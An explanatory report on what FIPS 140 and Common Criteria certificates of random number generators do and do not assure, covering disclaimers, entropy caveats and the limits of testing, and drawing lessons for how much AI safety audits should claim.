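# Certificates that test conformance but do not endorse security: what FIPS 140 and Common Criteria validation of random number generators suggests for AI safety audits

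## Certificates, random number generators and AI audits: the background

FIPS 140 and Common Criteria are government schemes for checking the security features of computer products. FIPS 140 is a United States standard for cryptographic modules, meaning the hardware, software or firmware that encrypts data, signs messages and generates keys. Common Criteria is an international standard that covers a wider range of products, including firewalls, operating systems and printers. Under both, an independent laboratory examines the product, and a government body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a conformance certificate, which is a statement that a named version of the product met the requirements of a named specification.

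The issuing bodies acknowledge the limits of their certificates. In *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), the current text of FIPS 140, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that conformance alone does not make a module secure. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which certifies products under Common Criteria in Canada, tells buyers that a certificate is not an endorsement.

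Auditors and standards bodies now issue certificates and audit statements about AI systems and the companies that build them, and they have to decide how much to claim. Governments with thirty years' practice in testing cryptography certify that a product conforms to a written specification, but will not certify that it is secure. Should AI certificates have the same limit, or should anyone certify that an AI system is safe?

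Much of the cryptographic evidence on this question comes from random number generators. A generator's output can look perfectly random and still be predictable to an attacker who knows or can guess its starting state, which makes generators an unusually clear example of what a test can miss.

### Who does what under FIPS 140

NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which the two governments announced in July 1995. Until then, according to the two organizations' *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), each government office assessed encryption products itself, with no common requirements, and vendors had to support each assessment separately.

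In a validation, the vendor first designs the module and defines its boundary. The certificate does not cover anything outside that boundary. The vendor then chooses and hires an accredited laboratory.

The laboratory works through a list of assertions copied word for word from the standard. For each assertion, the test requirements specify what evidence the vendor must supply and what the tester must do. Testers, who must each pass an exam of about a hundred questions, review documentation and source code and run the module. A laboratory may not test a module it helped design or build, or one in which it has an ownership stake. It may, however, work with the vendor to resolve failures before submitting anything, and it faces penalties for submitting a module that does not conform. The government reviewers should therefore receive only reports of success.

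CMVP reviewers read the laboratory's report and send back mostly technical questions. Once they are satisfied, the programme issues a certificate and adds the module to a public list. The buyer has to check that the version on offer is the version on the list. If the vendor changes the module without revalidating it, the validation lapses.

FIPS 140-3 has four security levels and eleven areas of requirements, including physical security, operator authentication and key handling. NIST intends the levels for different settings, from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected location. Modules at higher levels must meet stricter requirements.

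Module validation is only one of several kinds. The CMVP and a sister programme for algorithms issue separate certificates for separate things, and Barker, Kelsey and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Standards on Random Number Generation*, set out the steps for the parts of a generator:

- An algorithm certificate covers one implementation of an algorithm, such as a cipher or a hash function. The laboratory passes a set of inputs to the vendor, the vendor runs them and returns the outputs, and the algorithm programme checks the answers.
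- An entropy source certificate covers the physical or system process that supplies a generator's unpredictability. The vendor records at least a million samples, the laboratory runs an assessment tool on them and writes a report, and the CMVP reviews the documentation.
- A random bit generator certificate covers the complete generator. This kind is new. NIST published the specification behind it in September 2025, was accepting submissions by the time it updated NIST's *Entropy Validations* (2016) in May 2026, and listed new guidance on interpreting the specification in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* on 20 November 2026.
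- A module certificate covers everything inside the vendor's boundary, measured against FIPS 140 as a whole.

NIST warns in *Validated Modules*, the page where buyers look up certificates, that a product does not meet FIPS 140 simply because it uses an approved algorithm and holds an algorithm certificate. A FIPS 140 certificate also covers only the validated module, which is often one component of a larger product.

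### Who does what under Common Criteria

Common Criteria divides the work in much the same way, but the requirements are not fixed in advance. The developer writes a Security Target, a document that states what the developer claims the product does, and the laboratory evaluates the product against it. The product, or the part of it being evaluated, is called the "target of evaluation". To keep developers from each setting their own requirements, technical communities write Protection Profiles, which are reusable sets of requirements for one type of product, such as network firewalls. A developer can then claim conformance to a profile. Under the strictest form of that claim, "exact conformance", the evaluation may not go beyond the profile's scope.

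The developer hires the laboratory here as well. A national certification body oversees the technical work, issues the certificate and publishes a Certification Report on the results. Barker and colleagues describe the German process for products that contain a random number generator. The developer submits prototypes, a description of the generator and evidence that it meets the requirements of its class. The laboratory evaluates these and writes a report. The Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik (BSI), the federal office for information security, then checks the report and can demand more evidence before certifying the product.

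Part 1 of Common Criteria (2022) contains no criteria for the inherent quality of cryptographic algorithms and leaves any such assessment to the national schemes, so Germany needed its own rules. The BSI's rules for random number generators, AIS 20 and AIS 31, define classes of generator and the evidence each class requires.

Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022) defines seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 ("functionally tested") to EAL7 ("formally verified design and tested"). ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) is a newer edition of Part 5. "Assurance" here means the grounds for confidence that the product meets its stated functional requirements, so a higher level means more checking, not a stronger product. At EAL1 the evaluators test the product as a customer would receive it, read the guidance and search public sources for potential vulnerabilities.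 They can do this without the developer's help. From EAL4 they also examine the implementation. At EAL7 the developer has to supply formal, mathematical descriptions of the design.

Two companies could sell firewalls with identical code but hold Common Criteria certificates at different levels, one at EAL2 and the other at EAL4, because the second company paid for a more thorough evaluation. A product with modest claims at EAL4 may also protect its owner less than one with ambitious claims at EAL2. In FIPS 140, by contrast, a higher level puts further demands on the module itself. The contrast is only partial, because the search for vulnerabilities becomes more demanding as the EAL rises, and a weak product is therefore more likely to fail at EAL5 than at EAL2.

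Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), a developer needs only one certificate to sell in many countries. Some members produce certificates and others only agree to recognise them, as Common Criteria India's *International Partners* explains. According to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, the version in force since September 2014 covers evaluations against profiles that the members developed together. Otherwise, it covers assurance only up to EAL2, plus the developer's procedures for fixing flaws. A government that wants to rely on a foreign certificate for deeper checks must use another agreement or decide for itself whether to accept it. The European Union has its own Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC, and FMV/CSEC, the Swedish certification body, has written procedures for running the two side by side.

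### The parts of a random number generator

Modern encryption algorithms are public, so security depends on attackers being unable to guess the secret key. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, far too many to try. But a computer usually makes the key with a random number generator, and an attacker who can reproduce the generator's output has the key without attacking the algorithm.

A cryptographic generator has three parts. The first is an entropy source, which draws on something unpredictable. A physical source uses dedicated hardware to pick up, for example, thermal noise or the jitter in an electronic oscillator. A non-physical source uses system data such as timings, or human input such as mouse movements. *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2025) treats physical sources as generally more reliable, because the unpredictability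 of people and network events is hard to measure.

That number is the source's min-entropy, which depends on how likely an attacker's best single guess is to be right. If the most likely value of a sample has probability p, the sample has −log2(p) bits of min-entropy. An eight-bit sample whose most likely value occurs one time in 32 therefore has only five bits of min-entropy.

Conditioning, the second part, cleans up the raw samples, which tend to be biased or to depend on one another. One of the oldest methods, John von Neumann's, takes the bits in pairs, discards 00 and 11, and turns 01 into 0 and 10 into 1. If a source produces a 1 seventy per cent of the time, and each bit is independent of the last, then 01 and 10 each occur with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The method therefore outputs 0 and 1 with equal probability, but it discards 58 per cent of the pairs. Modern designs often use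 a cryptographic hash function instead. Neither kind of conditioning can add entropy, as Barker and colleagues point out, so the most it can do is pack the same entropy into fewer bits.

The third part is the deterministic random bit generator, or DRBG, an algorithm that stretches a short unpredictable seed into a long output. To start a DRBG at a security strength of 128 bits, NIST's 2025 recommendation requires 192 bits of entropy, one and a half times the security strength. A source that yields five bits of entropy per sample has to deliver 39 samples. Once seeded, the DRBG always produces the same output from the same seed and inputs. A good DRBG still gives some protection if an attacker learns its internal state. The attacker cannot work backwards to earlier outputs, and reseeding with fresh entropy prevents the attacker from predicting later ones.

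Barker and colleagues express the security goal as a guessing game. An attacker receives a string of bits, either from the generator or from an ideal random source, and has to decide which. If the generator has a security strength of s bits and the attacker can perform 2^w computations, with w no greater than s, the chance of a correct answer should be no better than

1/2 + 2^(w−s−1) + ε,

where ε is a small allowance of at most 2^−32. With s = 128 and w = 64, the attacker does barely better than a coin toss. With w = s the first two terms sum to 1, because an attacker who can try every internal state always wins.

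All of this assumes that the seed holds s bits of entropy. Suppose it holds only 32, because the source is weaker than its designer believed. The attacker can then run the same public algorithm on each of the roughly 4.3 billion possible seeds and try every key the generator could have produced. This takes hours at most on an ordinary computer. The output still looks random to anyone who does not run that search.

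A laboratory cannot check everything in NIST's specification, and the wording reflects this. Barker and colleagues write "shall" for a requirement that a laboratory can test by running the product or reading its code, and "must" for one that the validation programmes may be unable to test, such as a duty that falls on a system administrator.

### Testing, certification, audit and safety case

The international standard ISO/IEC 17000 defines the terms that product certifiers use. Testing means determining one or more characteristics of an object by following a set procedure. Attestation means issuing a statement, based on a decision, that the object has been shown to meet specified requirements. Certification is attestation by a third party, independent of both the supplier and the buyer. A supplier's attestation to its own product is called a declaration, and an authority's attestation to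 a laboratory's competence is called accreditation.

FIPS 140 has an example of each. A laboratory tests the module, the CMVP certifies it, and a separate NIST programme accredits the laboratory. The declaration is a signed letter in which the vendor states that its product is, or contains, a validated module. NIST advises buyers to ask for this letter, and they can check it against the public list. Attestation and certification both depend on "specified requirements", so without a written specification a laboratory can still measure things, but nobody can certify the result.

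The language of AI assurance is less settled. An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, usually with a set of tasks and a scoring rule. In ISO terms this is testing, often with no requirement that the model must meet. Under Common Criteria, "evaluation" instead means the laboratory's whole examination of a product. In an AI audit, an independent party uses non-public information to assess a developer's systems, claims or practices. The audit may end in an attestation or only in a report of findings.

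A management-system certificate applies to an organisation, not to its AI models. An auditor who certifies a company to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, attests that the company has the required policies and procedures for developing or using AI. The company could hold that certificate even if its latest model behaves badly.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. The developer normally writes the case and a reviewer or regulator decides whether it is convincing, so both must directly address whether the system is safe enough. Cryptographic certifiers, by contrast, decline to endorse the security of the products they certify.

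## What FIPS 140 and Common Criteria certificates say and what they disclaim

A buyer who wants to know the limits of a certificate has several documents to read. For FIPS 140 these are the standard, a signed certificate and the module's entry on NIST's website. For Common Criteria they are the standard, the certificate and a Certification Report, and the four recent German reports discussed below run to between 25 and 36 pages each. All of these documents contain disclaimers, and most of the disclaimers belong to one of five kinds:

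| Kind of statement | What a buyer learns | Same text for every product? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-endorsement | The issuing body does not recommend or vouch for the product | Yes |
| No warranty | The issuing body makes no promise that the product will work or stay secure | Yes |
| Scope exclusion | Nobody assessed a given property, so the buyer has to look elsewhere | Mostly |
| Condition of use | The certificate holds only for a stated version, setting or environment | Partly |
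| Named property left unassured | This product may lack something specific that a buyer would expect of it | No |

### Endorsement and warranty

NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security sign one certificate for each month's validations. The *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* for January (NIST, 2026) covers 37 modules, including an encryption library for Ubuntu Linux, several Juniper routers and an encrypted USB drive. The agencies "hereby validate the FIPS 140 Series testing results" of the modules, so they are confirming the laboratories' results. They give no warranty, and they note at the foot of the page that the FIPS 140 mark does not imply endorsement.

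NIST's *Use of FIPS 140-3 or FIPS 140-2 Logo and Phrases* lets vendors print the logo on packaging and brochures only with the certificate number and a set phrase. The phrase is "FIPS 140-3 validated" if the module is the product, and "FIPS 140-3 Inside" if the product contains a module. NIST says that validation "in no way constitutes or implies product endorsement". It can withdraw permission to use the logo, and it refers the case to its lawyers if a company without permission refuses to stop using it.

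In clause 13 of the standard, NIST goes further than declining to endorse and writes that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". The module's operator must ensure that its security is good enough for the owner of the information, and that someone has acknowledged and accepted the remaining risk. According to the same clause, the main aim in designing a secure system is to make any attack cost more than the attacker could gain. NIST has a practical reason to leave this judgement to the operator, since a laboratory does not know what information the module will protect.

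The German wording is similar. In its certificate for a BlackBerry server that manages an organisation's phones and tablets, BSI (2025) declines to endorse the product or give any warranty. The disclaimer also covers "any other organisation that recognises or gives effect to this certificate". A government that accepts the certificate under the CCRA is therefore not endorsing the server either.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security uses almost the same words, but it also recommends buying certified products, partly because "using certified products reduces risk of compromise". These positions are compatible, because a government can believe that certified firewalls are safer on average than uncertified ones without vouching for any particular firewall. The Canadian programme publishes what it calls endorsement statements for Protection Profiles, which are specifications, but not for the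 products that meet them. In January 2026 it formally endorsed one profile for network devices and another for printers and similar machines.

Evaluators can reach conclusions about a product's security even when the report includes a non-endorsement clause. In a report on an Infineon smart-card chip, BSI (2026) declines to guarantee or endorse the chip but reports that penetration tests confirmed its resistance to attackers with "high attack potential" in its intended environment. Attack potential is the Common Criteria measure of the effort behind an attack, including the attacker's expertise and resources. In a report on Swissbit software that provides cryptographic services to other programs, BSI (2025) considered only attackers with "Basic" potential. The evaluators established far more about the chip than about the software, but the disclaimers are much the same, so a buyer can see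 the difference only by reading the results.

### Properties that nobody assessed

The January certificate contains the sentence "No reliability test has been performed". NIST and the Canadian centre do not define reliability in the certificate, but engineers ordinarily use the word to mean that a device keeps working over time and under load. A validated module could presumably crash often and still conform.

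NIST states a broader exclusion on the page where buyers look up certificates. FIPS 140 has no requirements about a module's supply chain or its supplier's reliability, reputation or ownership, so the programme does not assess them. Two vendors with identical modules would get the same result even if a hostile government owned one of the vendors. NIST leaves these matters to the buyer. It also has not checked the vendors' module descriptions in the official listing, or tested any algorithm that the listing marks as "other".

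Common Criteria gives the developer more say in what the evaluators examine than FIPS 140 does. The introduction to Common Criteria Part 1 warns that irrelevant security properties or unsuitable methods "can result in meaningless evaluation results", and that an evaluation "has meaning only in the context of the security properties that were evaluated" and of the methods used. Suppose a developer's Security Target for a firewall covers administrator logins and audit logs but not traffic filtering. Even if the evaluators did their work perfectly, the certificate would be of little use to someone who wants to keep attackers out of a network. Buyers therefore need to read the Security Target before they rely on the certificate.

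The 2022 edition of Common Criteria repeats this warning, and the exclusion of the inherent quality of cryptographic algorithms, almost word for word from the 2017 edition. The 2017 edition also did not specifically cover the control of electromagnetic emanations, the signals that leak from working equipment, but the 2022 list of exclusions omits this subject.

Part 1 leaves the assessment of cryptographic algorithms to the national schemes, but BSI does not fill the whole gap. In all four recent reports it excludes the strength of the algorithms from its vulnerability results. The legal reference behind the exclusion has changed:

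- In September 2025, in the BlackBerry report, BSI cited section 9, paragraph 4, clause 2 of the BSI Act, the law under which it issues certificates.
- On 6 December 2025 a revised BSI Act came into force, as the law firm's briefing SZA's *Aktuelle Entwicklungen im Bereich Cybersicherheit* (2026) explains. The contents list in Lexmea's *BSIG 2025*, an online copy of the new Act, has certification in sections 52 to 55.
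- On 17 February 2026, in the Infineon report, BSI cited section 52, paragraph 4, clause 2.

Not every document reflects the change. BSI (2026), a report dated 11 February 2026 on secunet software for issuing digital certificates, lists the new Act among its rules but still cites section 9 for the missing rating. Section 9 of the new Act is in the part about BSI itself, so the reference looks like a leftover from an old template.

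The scope of the exclusion differs too. In the BlackBerry report, BSI excludes algorithms for encryption and decryption, and their implementation. In the Infineon report, which it issued under the EU scheme, it excludes the strength and suitability of all the chip's cryptographic algorithms and does not mention their implementation. Elsewhere in that report, BSI says the evaluation found no implementation weaknesses in the program that loads software onto the chip, although it had not assessed the strength of that program's cryptography.

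BSI gives buyers a rough guide to strength. It warns that functions with a security level below 120 bits "can no longer be regarded as secure without considering the application context". The BlackBerry and Infineon reports each include a table showing which functions meet that level. BlackBerry's server, for example, accepts some RSA signatures with 2,048-bit keys, which BSI rates between 100 and 120 bits. It has to accept them because some outside services, such as push notifications, still use them.

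The Infineon table lists seven random number generators and the class each corresponds to under BSI's rules, but the column for the 120-bit verdict contains only a dash for each. BSI reports that the evaluators applied AIS 20 and AIS 31, so they did examine the generators. A buyer learns what type of generator the chip has and which set of requirements it met, but gets no figure for the strength of its output.

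### Conditions on version, settings and surroundings

Certificates under both schemes apply to particular versions, so users may have to choose between a certified version with known vulnerabilities and a repaired version without a certificate. On 23 October 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security reported vulnerabilities in a certified build of NetScaler, a Citrix networking product, and advised users to install a later build, which it noted "has not been Common Criteria certified". It had given the same advice about the same certified build in August and September. BSI tells users in this position to ask for a new certification and, until it arrives, to decide for themselves whether to install the uncertified update.

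Certificates also expire. BSI limits its own to five years because attack methods improve, and it recommends more frequent reassessment, such as every year, for users who need current results. In its BlackBerry report, BSI also reserves the right to revoke the certificate, especially if an exploitable vulnerability becomes known. The validity section of its Swissbit report, issued less than six months earlier, does not include that sentence.

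Many FIPS 140 conditions concern the module's settings. NIST's *Caveats* lists the standard wording for FIPS 140-3, which reviewers can change or extend for a particular module. The caveat "When operated in approved mode" means the module also has a mode that does not meet the standard, and a user who selects that mode loses the protection the laboratory tested. A stricter caveat requires the user to install and configure the module as its documentation specifies, and NIST does not consider the module validated until they do. Other caveats require tamper-evident seals, or forbid protocols such as TLS and SSH in approved mode because nobody has validated the function that derives their keys.

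Common Criteria reports contain the longest lists of conditions, which are the developer's assumptions about the product's surroundings. BSI reproduces 29 of these assumptions for the secunet software. Some are technical, such as reliable time stamps and a separate device for storing keys. Others require users to cooperate, administrators to be competent and "non-hostile", and staff to be trained against attackers who try to trick them. The vendor must also repair the security flaws that users find. These expectations are sensible, but an organisation that cannot meet them is running the software outside the conditions of its certificate.

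A condition can also make one certificate depend on another. Swissbit's software gets some of its random numbers from a hardware platform that the Common Criteria evaluation did not cover. That platform has its own FIPS 140 certificate at Level 4, the highest. BSI allows production installations only on this platform, so a buyer needs to check both certificates. This takes some care because BSI refers to the platform's certificate as FIPS 140-2 in some places and FIPS 140-3 in others.

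### Caveats about keys and entropy

Seven of the caveats on NIST's list concern keys or entropy. The best known is "No assurance of the minimum strength of generated SSPs (e.g., keys)". An SSP ("sensitive security parameter") here means a key or another secret value that the module generates.

NIST attaches this caveat when a module takes the entropy for its seed from outside its boundary and the CMVP has not evaluated that entropy. It is natural to build a software library this way, with the DRBG inside the library and the seed supplied by the operating system or application. The laboratory can check that the DRBG turns a given seed into the correct output, but it cannot check the seeds that customers' computers will supply later.

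Suppose a bank and a hospital install the same validated library. The bank seeds it from a well-tested hardware source, and the hospital seeds it from the clock of a newly started virtual machine, which provides perhaps 32 bits of entropy. The bank's 256-bit keys can have their full strength, but an attacker can find the hospital's by trying every possible seed. Both have the same certificate, and the library conforms to the standard in both places.

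NIST uses a milder caveat when it knows the entropy is limited but adequate: "The module generates SSPs (e.g., keys) whose strengths are modified by available entropy". If a module makes 256-bit keys from a seed with 128 bits of entropy, an attacker has to search at most 2^128 seeds, not 2^256 keys. The caveat applies only if the entropy is at least 112 bits, so the buyer still knows a minimum. At 112 bits, an attacker who tried a trillion possibilities a second would need more than 160 trillion years to try all 2^112. BSI would still want the buyer to consider the application, because 112 bits is below its threshold of 120.

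The other entropy caveats describe variations on these two cases:

- Two versions of the milder caveat cover modules that generate random strings for other purposes, either instead of keys or in addition to them.
- "When entropy is externally loaded" introduces a conditional version of the "no assurance" caveat. The module can use either an entropy source that meets NIST's requirements or entropy that the operator supplies. The operator decides which, and so decides whether the warning applies.
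- A separate "no assurance" caveat covers keys that the module did not generate but received from outside, and any further keys that it establishes with them.
- The strictest caveat forbids making keys or other SSPs from the DRBG's output. NIST attaches it when a module has a DRBG but the entropy source behind it does not meet the requirements.

NIST also uses caveats to tell buyers about gaps unrelated to entropy. For example, some modules require an operator to log in to unlock certain services, but then don't check who uses them. The vendor assumes that something outside the module controls access.

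### Why a specific caveat is more useful than a general disclaimer

The non-endorsement clause is on every certificate, so it cannot help a buyer choose between two products, but the entropy caveat can, because only some certificates carry it. In an invented example, 80 of 100 validated modules have their own tested entropy source, and the other 20 take their seed from outside and carry the "no assurance" caveat. Once installed, two of the 80 and six of the 20 generate weak keys. A buyer who knows only that NIST endorses none of the 100 should put the chance of weak keys at 8 per cent. That chance rises to 30 per cent if the buyer's module carries the caveat and falls to 2.5 per cent if it does not.

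The buyer also learns from the caveat that the weak point is the seed, and can ask the vendor for its source and evidence of its entropy, or choose a module with its own entropy source. An operator asked to accept the remaining risk under clause 13 cannot tell from that clause alone what the risk is.

Keys can be good despite the "no assurance" caveat, as the bank's are in the example above. Reviewers can attach a caveat only to a gap they know about, so a module without one may still have a flaw that everybody missed. In either scheme, only the general disclaimer covers such flaws.

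Caveats also don't help buyers who never see them. The signed certificate for January 2026 lists 37 modules without their caveats, and NIST and the Canadian centre refer readers to the website for those. The marketing phrase "FIPS 140-3 validated" comes with a certificate number but no caveat, so a vendor can follow the rules for the mark without mentioning that nobody has assessed the strength of the keys. A careful buyer will look up the number, but BSI puts more of the burden on the seller. Under its national scheme, a company that advertises a certificate must refer to the Certification Report and give customers the report, the Security Target and the user guidance.

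### Interim validation

The FIPS 140 caveat "Interim validation" concerns the government's review, not the module, so it fits none of the five kinds well. A module with this caveat has been through full laboratory testing, and the CMVP has validated it as complying with FIPS 140-3. But the CMVP reviewed the submission "only for completeness", according to NIST, and skipped the usual technical review.

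The CMVP's review is the only check by a body the vendor did not hire. When that check is much lighter, the buyer relies more on the laboratory's competence and honesty, although the threat of penalties still gives some protection.

NIST compensates by giving an interim validation an earlier expiry date. Before that date, the vendor can submit a follow-up report for the CMVP to review. If the CMVP finds no problems, it removes the caveat and extends the validation to five years. If it finds that the module does not comply, it lets the vendor correct the problem before moving the certificate to the historical or revoked list. In the meantime, the module stays on the same active list as fully reviewed modules, and a buyer can distinguish it only by the caveat and the earlier expiry date.

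## What testing a random number generator can show

A laboratory can check a DRBG by comparing its outputs with the correct ones, because each input has exactly one correct output. An entropy source has no correct output to compare against, so the laboratory has to judge how hard its samples are to guess. NIST Special Publications (SP) 800-90A, B and C cover the parts of a generator. BSI's joint technical reference for AIS 20 and AIS 31 is usually known as AIS 20/31.

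| Document | Subject | Current version | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-90A | DRBG | Revision 1 | Known-answer tests |
| SP 800-90B | Entropy source | January 2018 | Entropy estimates, restart tests and a design argument |
| SP 800-90C | Complete generator | September 2025 | Laboratory report on how the parts fit together |
| AIS 20/31 | Deterministic and true generators | Version 3.0, September 2024 | Stochastic model for a physical source, security proof for a DRBG |

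NIST is planning a second revision of SP 800-90A and took comments on the current text until 4 November 2025.

### Known-answer tests

In a known-answer test, the laboratory gives a DRBG fixed inputs and compares its outputs with known correct answers. Hall (2009) describes an early version in *The NIST SP 800-90 Deterministic Random Bit Generator Validation System (DRBGVS)*, with 15 trials for each combination of algorithm and settings. In a typical trial, the implementation took a seed, produced an unchecked block of bits, reseeded, and produced a second block for comparison with the correct answer. If the implementation had updated its internal state incorrectly after the first block, the second block would have been wrong.

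This is a good way to find honest mistakes. A bug that affects every input, such as reading bytes in the wrong order, has practically no chance of producing the right 160 bits. But 15 trials would almost certainly miss a bug that affects one input in a billion. Hall warns that a pass does not imply complete conformance because the tests sample so few cases, and that the tests are not designed to catch deliberate misrepresentation. A dishonest vendor could ship code that gives the right answers for the laboratory's seeds but uses the device's serial number as its seed in the field.

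NIST now runs these tests through an automated server. *ACVP Deterministic Random Bit Generator (DRBG) Algorithm JSON Specification* (Vassilev, 2026) lists what they leave out. The server supplies all the randomness, so the tests do not cover the vendor's entropy source. They also omit the DRBG's health checks, its error handling and the automatic reseeding that should follow a very large number of requests. A pass therefore shows that the implementation computes the specified function on the inputs tried, which is why a library can pass and still carry the "no assurance" caveat about its keys.

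The specified function also has to be a good one. Hall's tests covered the DRBG Dual EC, and a faithful implementation of it would have passed. *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (Ye, Green and colleagues, 2017) explains that Dual EC's design lets whoever chose one of its constants work out its internal state from a small amount of output.

### Statistical tests

Statistical tests use only the generator's output. The best-known collection is NIST's SP 800-22, *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Bassham, Rukhin and colleagues, 2010), which has 15 tests. The simplest counts the ones. A million fair bits contain 500,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 500. A count of 501,000 is two standard deviations too high. A fair source produces a count at least that far from the average about 5 per cent of the time, so a test that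 rejects only the most extreme 1 per cent of results would accept it. A count of 510,000 is 20 standard deviations too high and would fail at any reasonable threshold.

AES, the standard cipher, illustrates what such tests miss. In counter mode, it encrypts the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on under one fixed key. Nobody knows a practical way to tell the result from coin tosses without the key. A statistical test that could do so reliably would amount to an attack on AES, and cryptographers have spent decades looking for one. The AES output therefore passes the suite as often as an ideal source would.

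An attacker who has the key can compute every past and future bit, so the output has no entropy for that attacker. *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (SP 800-90B; Sönmez Turan, Barker and colleagues, 2018) defines entropy relative to what someone knows before seeing the output. A tester who has only the output cannot find out whether an attacker has the key, even with more data or better tests, because the bits are the same either way.

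Ye and colleagues write that it is easy to implement some of NIST's approved DRBGs so that someone with detailed knowledge of the code can predict the output, while everyone else finds it indistinguishable from random. A generator can also pass the test suite without a strong cipher. Saarinen (2022) writes in *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests* that even the weakest pseudorandom generators pass easily.

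The tests also reject usable sources. Sönmez Turan and colleagues say that raw samples from an entropy source will almost always fail tests for unbiased, independent bits. A source whose bits are independent and equal 1 with probability 0.7 would fail the first test. But each bit has about 0.51 bits of min-entropy, so 374 of them contain the 192 bits of min-entropy that a DRBG needs for a security strength of 128 bits.

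Bassham and colleagues wrote in 2010 that no set of statistical tests "can absolutely certify a generator" for a particular application, and that testing is no substitute for cryptanalysis. Saarinen complains that people frequently use the suite as a substitute anyway. In April 2022, NIST (2022) announced that it would revise SP 800-22 to clarify its purpose, "in particular rejecting its use for assessing cryptographic random number generators". NIST had not started drafting the revision then. To help with the revision, *Testing the tests* catalogues imprecise constants, wrong worked examples and bugs in the official code.

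Statistical tests are still useful because a bad enough failure shows that something is broken, as when a generator's final output contains 510,000 ones in a million bits. The German evaluators run four such tests on a physical generator's output, and Barker and colleagues explain that the results cannot verify a claim about entropy but may disprove it.

### Estimating min-entropy

NIST rates an entropy source by its min-entropy, H = −log2(p_max), where p_max is the probability of the most likely sample. Nobody can observe p_max directly, so the laboratory estimates it. In the simplest method, the most-common-value estimate, the laboratory finds the share p̂ of the most common value among L samples and takes the upper end of a 99 per cent confidence interval:

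p_u = p̂ + 2.576 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/(L − 1)).

Suppose a million bits contain 501,000 ones. Then p̂ is 0.501, the square root is about 0.0005, and p_u is about 0.5023. The estimate is −log2(0.5023), or about 0.993 bits of min-entropy per bit. Even exactly 500,000 ones would give an estimate of only 0.996, so this method cannot give any source an estimate of a full bit per bit from a million bits.

The confidence interval allows for an unlucky sample, but not for a source that violates the formula's assumption that samples are independent and identically distributed (IID). For example, if each bit has a 75 per cent chance of repeating the one before it, ones and zeros are still equally common in the long run, so the estimate is again about 0.996. But an attacker who has seen one bit can guess the next with 75 per cent success, so the true figure is −log2(0.75), or about 0.415. A designer who trusted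 the estimate would collect 193 bits to get 192 bits of entropy, but would get only about 81.

NIST guards against this by letting a laboratory rely on the most-common-value estimate alone only if the vendor argues from the design that the samples are IID and the data do not contradict the claim. One check shuffles the data 10,000 times and calculates 11 statistics for each shuffled version, such as the length of the longest run. Shuffling should make little difference to IID data, but it would break up the long runs from the source in the example and expose the dependence.

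Data that fail any check, or come without an IID claim, go through a battery of ten estimators, and the source gets the lowest of their estimates. *How Random is Your RNG?* describes an earlier draft with only five. One of the ten, the Markov estimate, measures how often each bit value follows the other. For the source that tends to repeat itself, it would give about 0.42, very close to the true value. Four others predict each sample from earlier ones and base the estimate on how accurate the predictions are.

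The accuracy of these methods can be checked when the true min-entropy is known. Sönmez Turan and colleagues give an example with pairs of samples, each A or B. The probabilities of AA, AB, BA and BB are 0.104, 0.332, 0.239 and 0.325. The best guess for a pair is AB, so the true min-entropy is −log2(0.332)/2, or 0.795 per sample. The most-common-value method ignores the pairing and uses only the overall share of B, 61 per cent, which gives 0.712. This estimate is too low, which is the safe direction, but they say that the method typically overestimates when samples are not IID. The estimators can also disagree. On a 40-bit string that NIST uses for illustration, the collision estimate, which measures how soon a value repeats, is 0.448 and the Markov estimate is 0.761. Forty bits is far too few for a real test, but the difference is a reason to take the lowest estimate.

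All ten estimators would still give AES in counter mode a high score. They detect the kinds of dependence their designers thought of, and a good cipher's output has none of those. Sönmez Turan and colleagues explicitly assume that the developer understands how the source behaves and "has made a good-faith effort" to build a suitable one.

### How the design argument and the measurements fit together

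Because the estimators are not sufficient on their own, entropy source validation starts with the vendor's explanation. The vendor must explain where the unpredictability comes from and why the entropy rate should stay steady across the stated range of temperatures and other operating conditions. The vendor must also state how much entropy each sample has and support that figure with a technical argument.

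The source's initial entropy rating is the lowest of the vendor's figure and the measured ones. If the vendor claims 0.8 bits of entropy per output bit and the estimators give 0.95, the rating is 0.8. Measurement can lower the rating below the vendor's claim but never raise it above that claim, so a source cannot get a high rating just because its output looks random.

The estimates use raw samples, taken before conditioning. Conditioning with a hash function would hide any weakness, since even the hashes of 0, 1, 2 and so on look random. The laboratory can collect the samples itself or watch the vendor do it. The vendor may also collect them in advance and sign a statement that it followed the documented process, in which case the measurements also depend on the vendor's honesty.

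One long recording can miss a weakness that appears only at start-up. A source may run unpredictably for hours but begin in nearly the same way each time the device is switched on, which is dangerous if the device makes its keys straight after booting. Restart tests check for this. The tester restarts the source 1,000 times, collects 1,000 samples each time and arranges them in a grid with one row per restart. If the source always began with the same 1,000 samples, each row could look fine, but every column would consist of one repeated value. The laboratory estimates entropy along the rows and down the columns. The source fails if either estimate is less than half the initial rating. Otherwise, its rating becomes the lowest of the initial rating and the two estimates.

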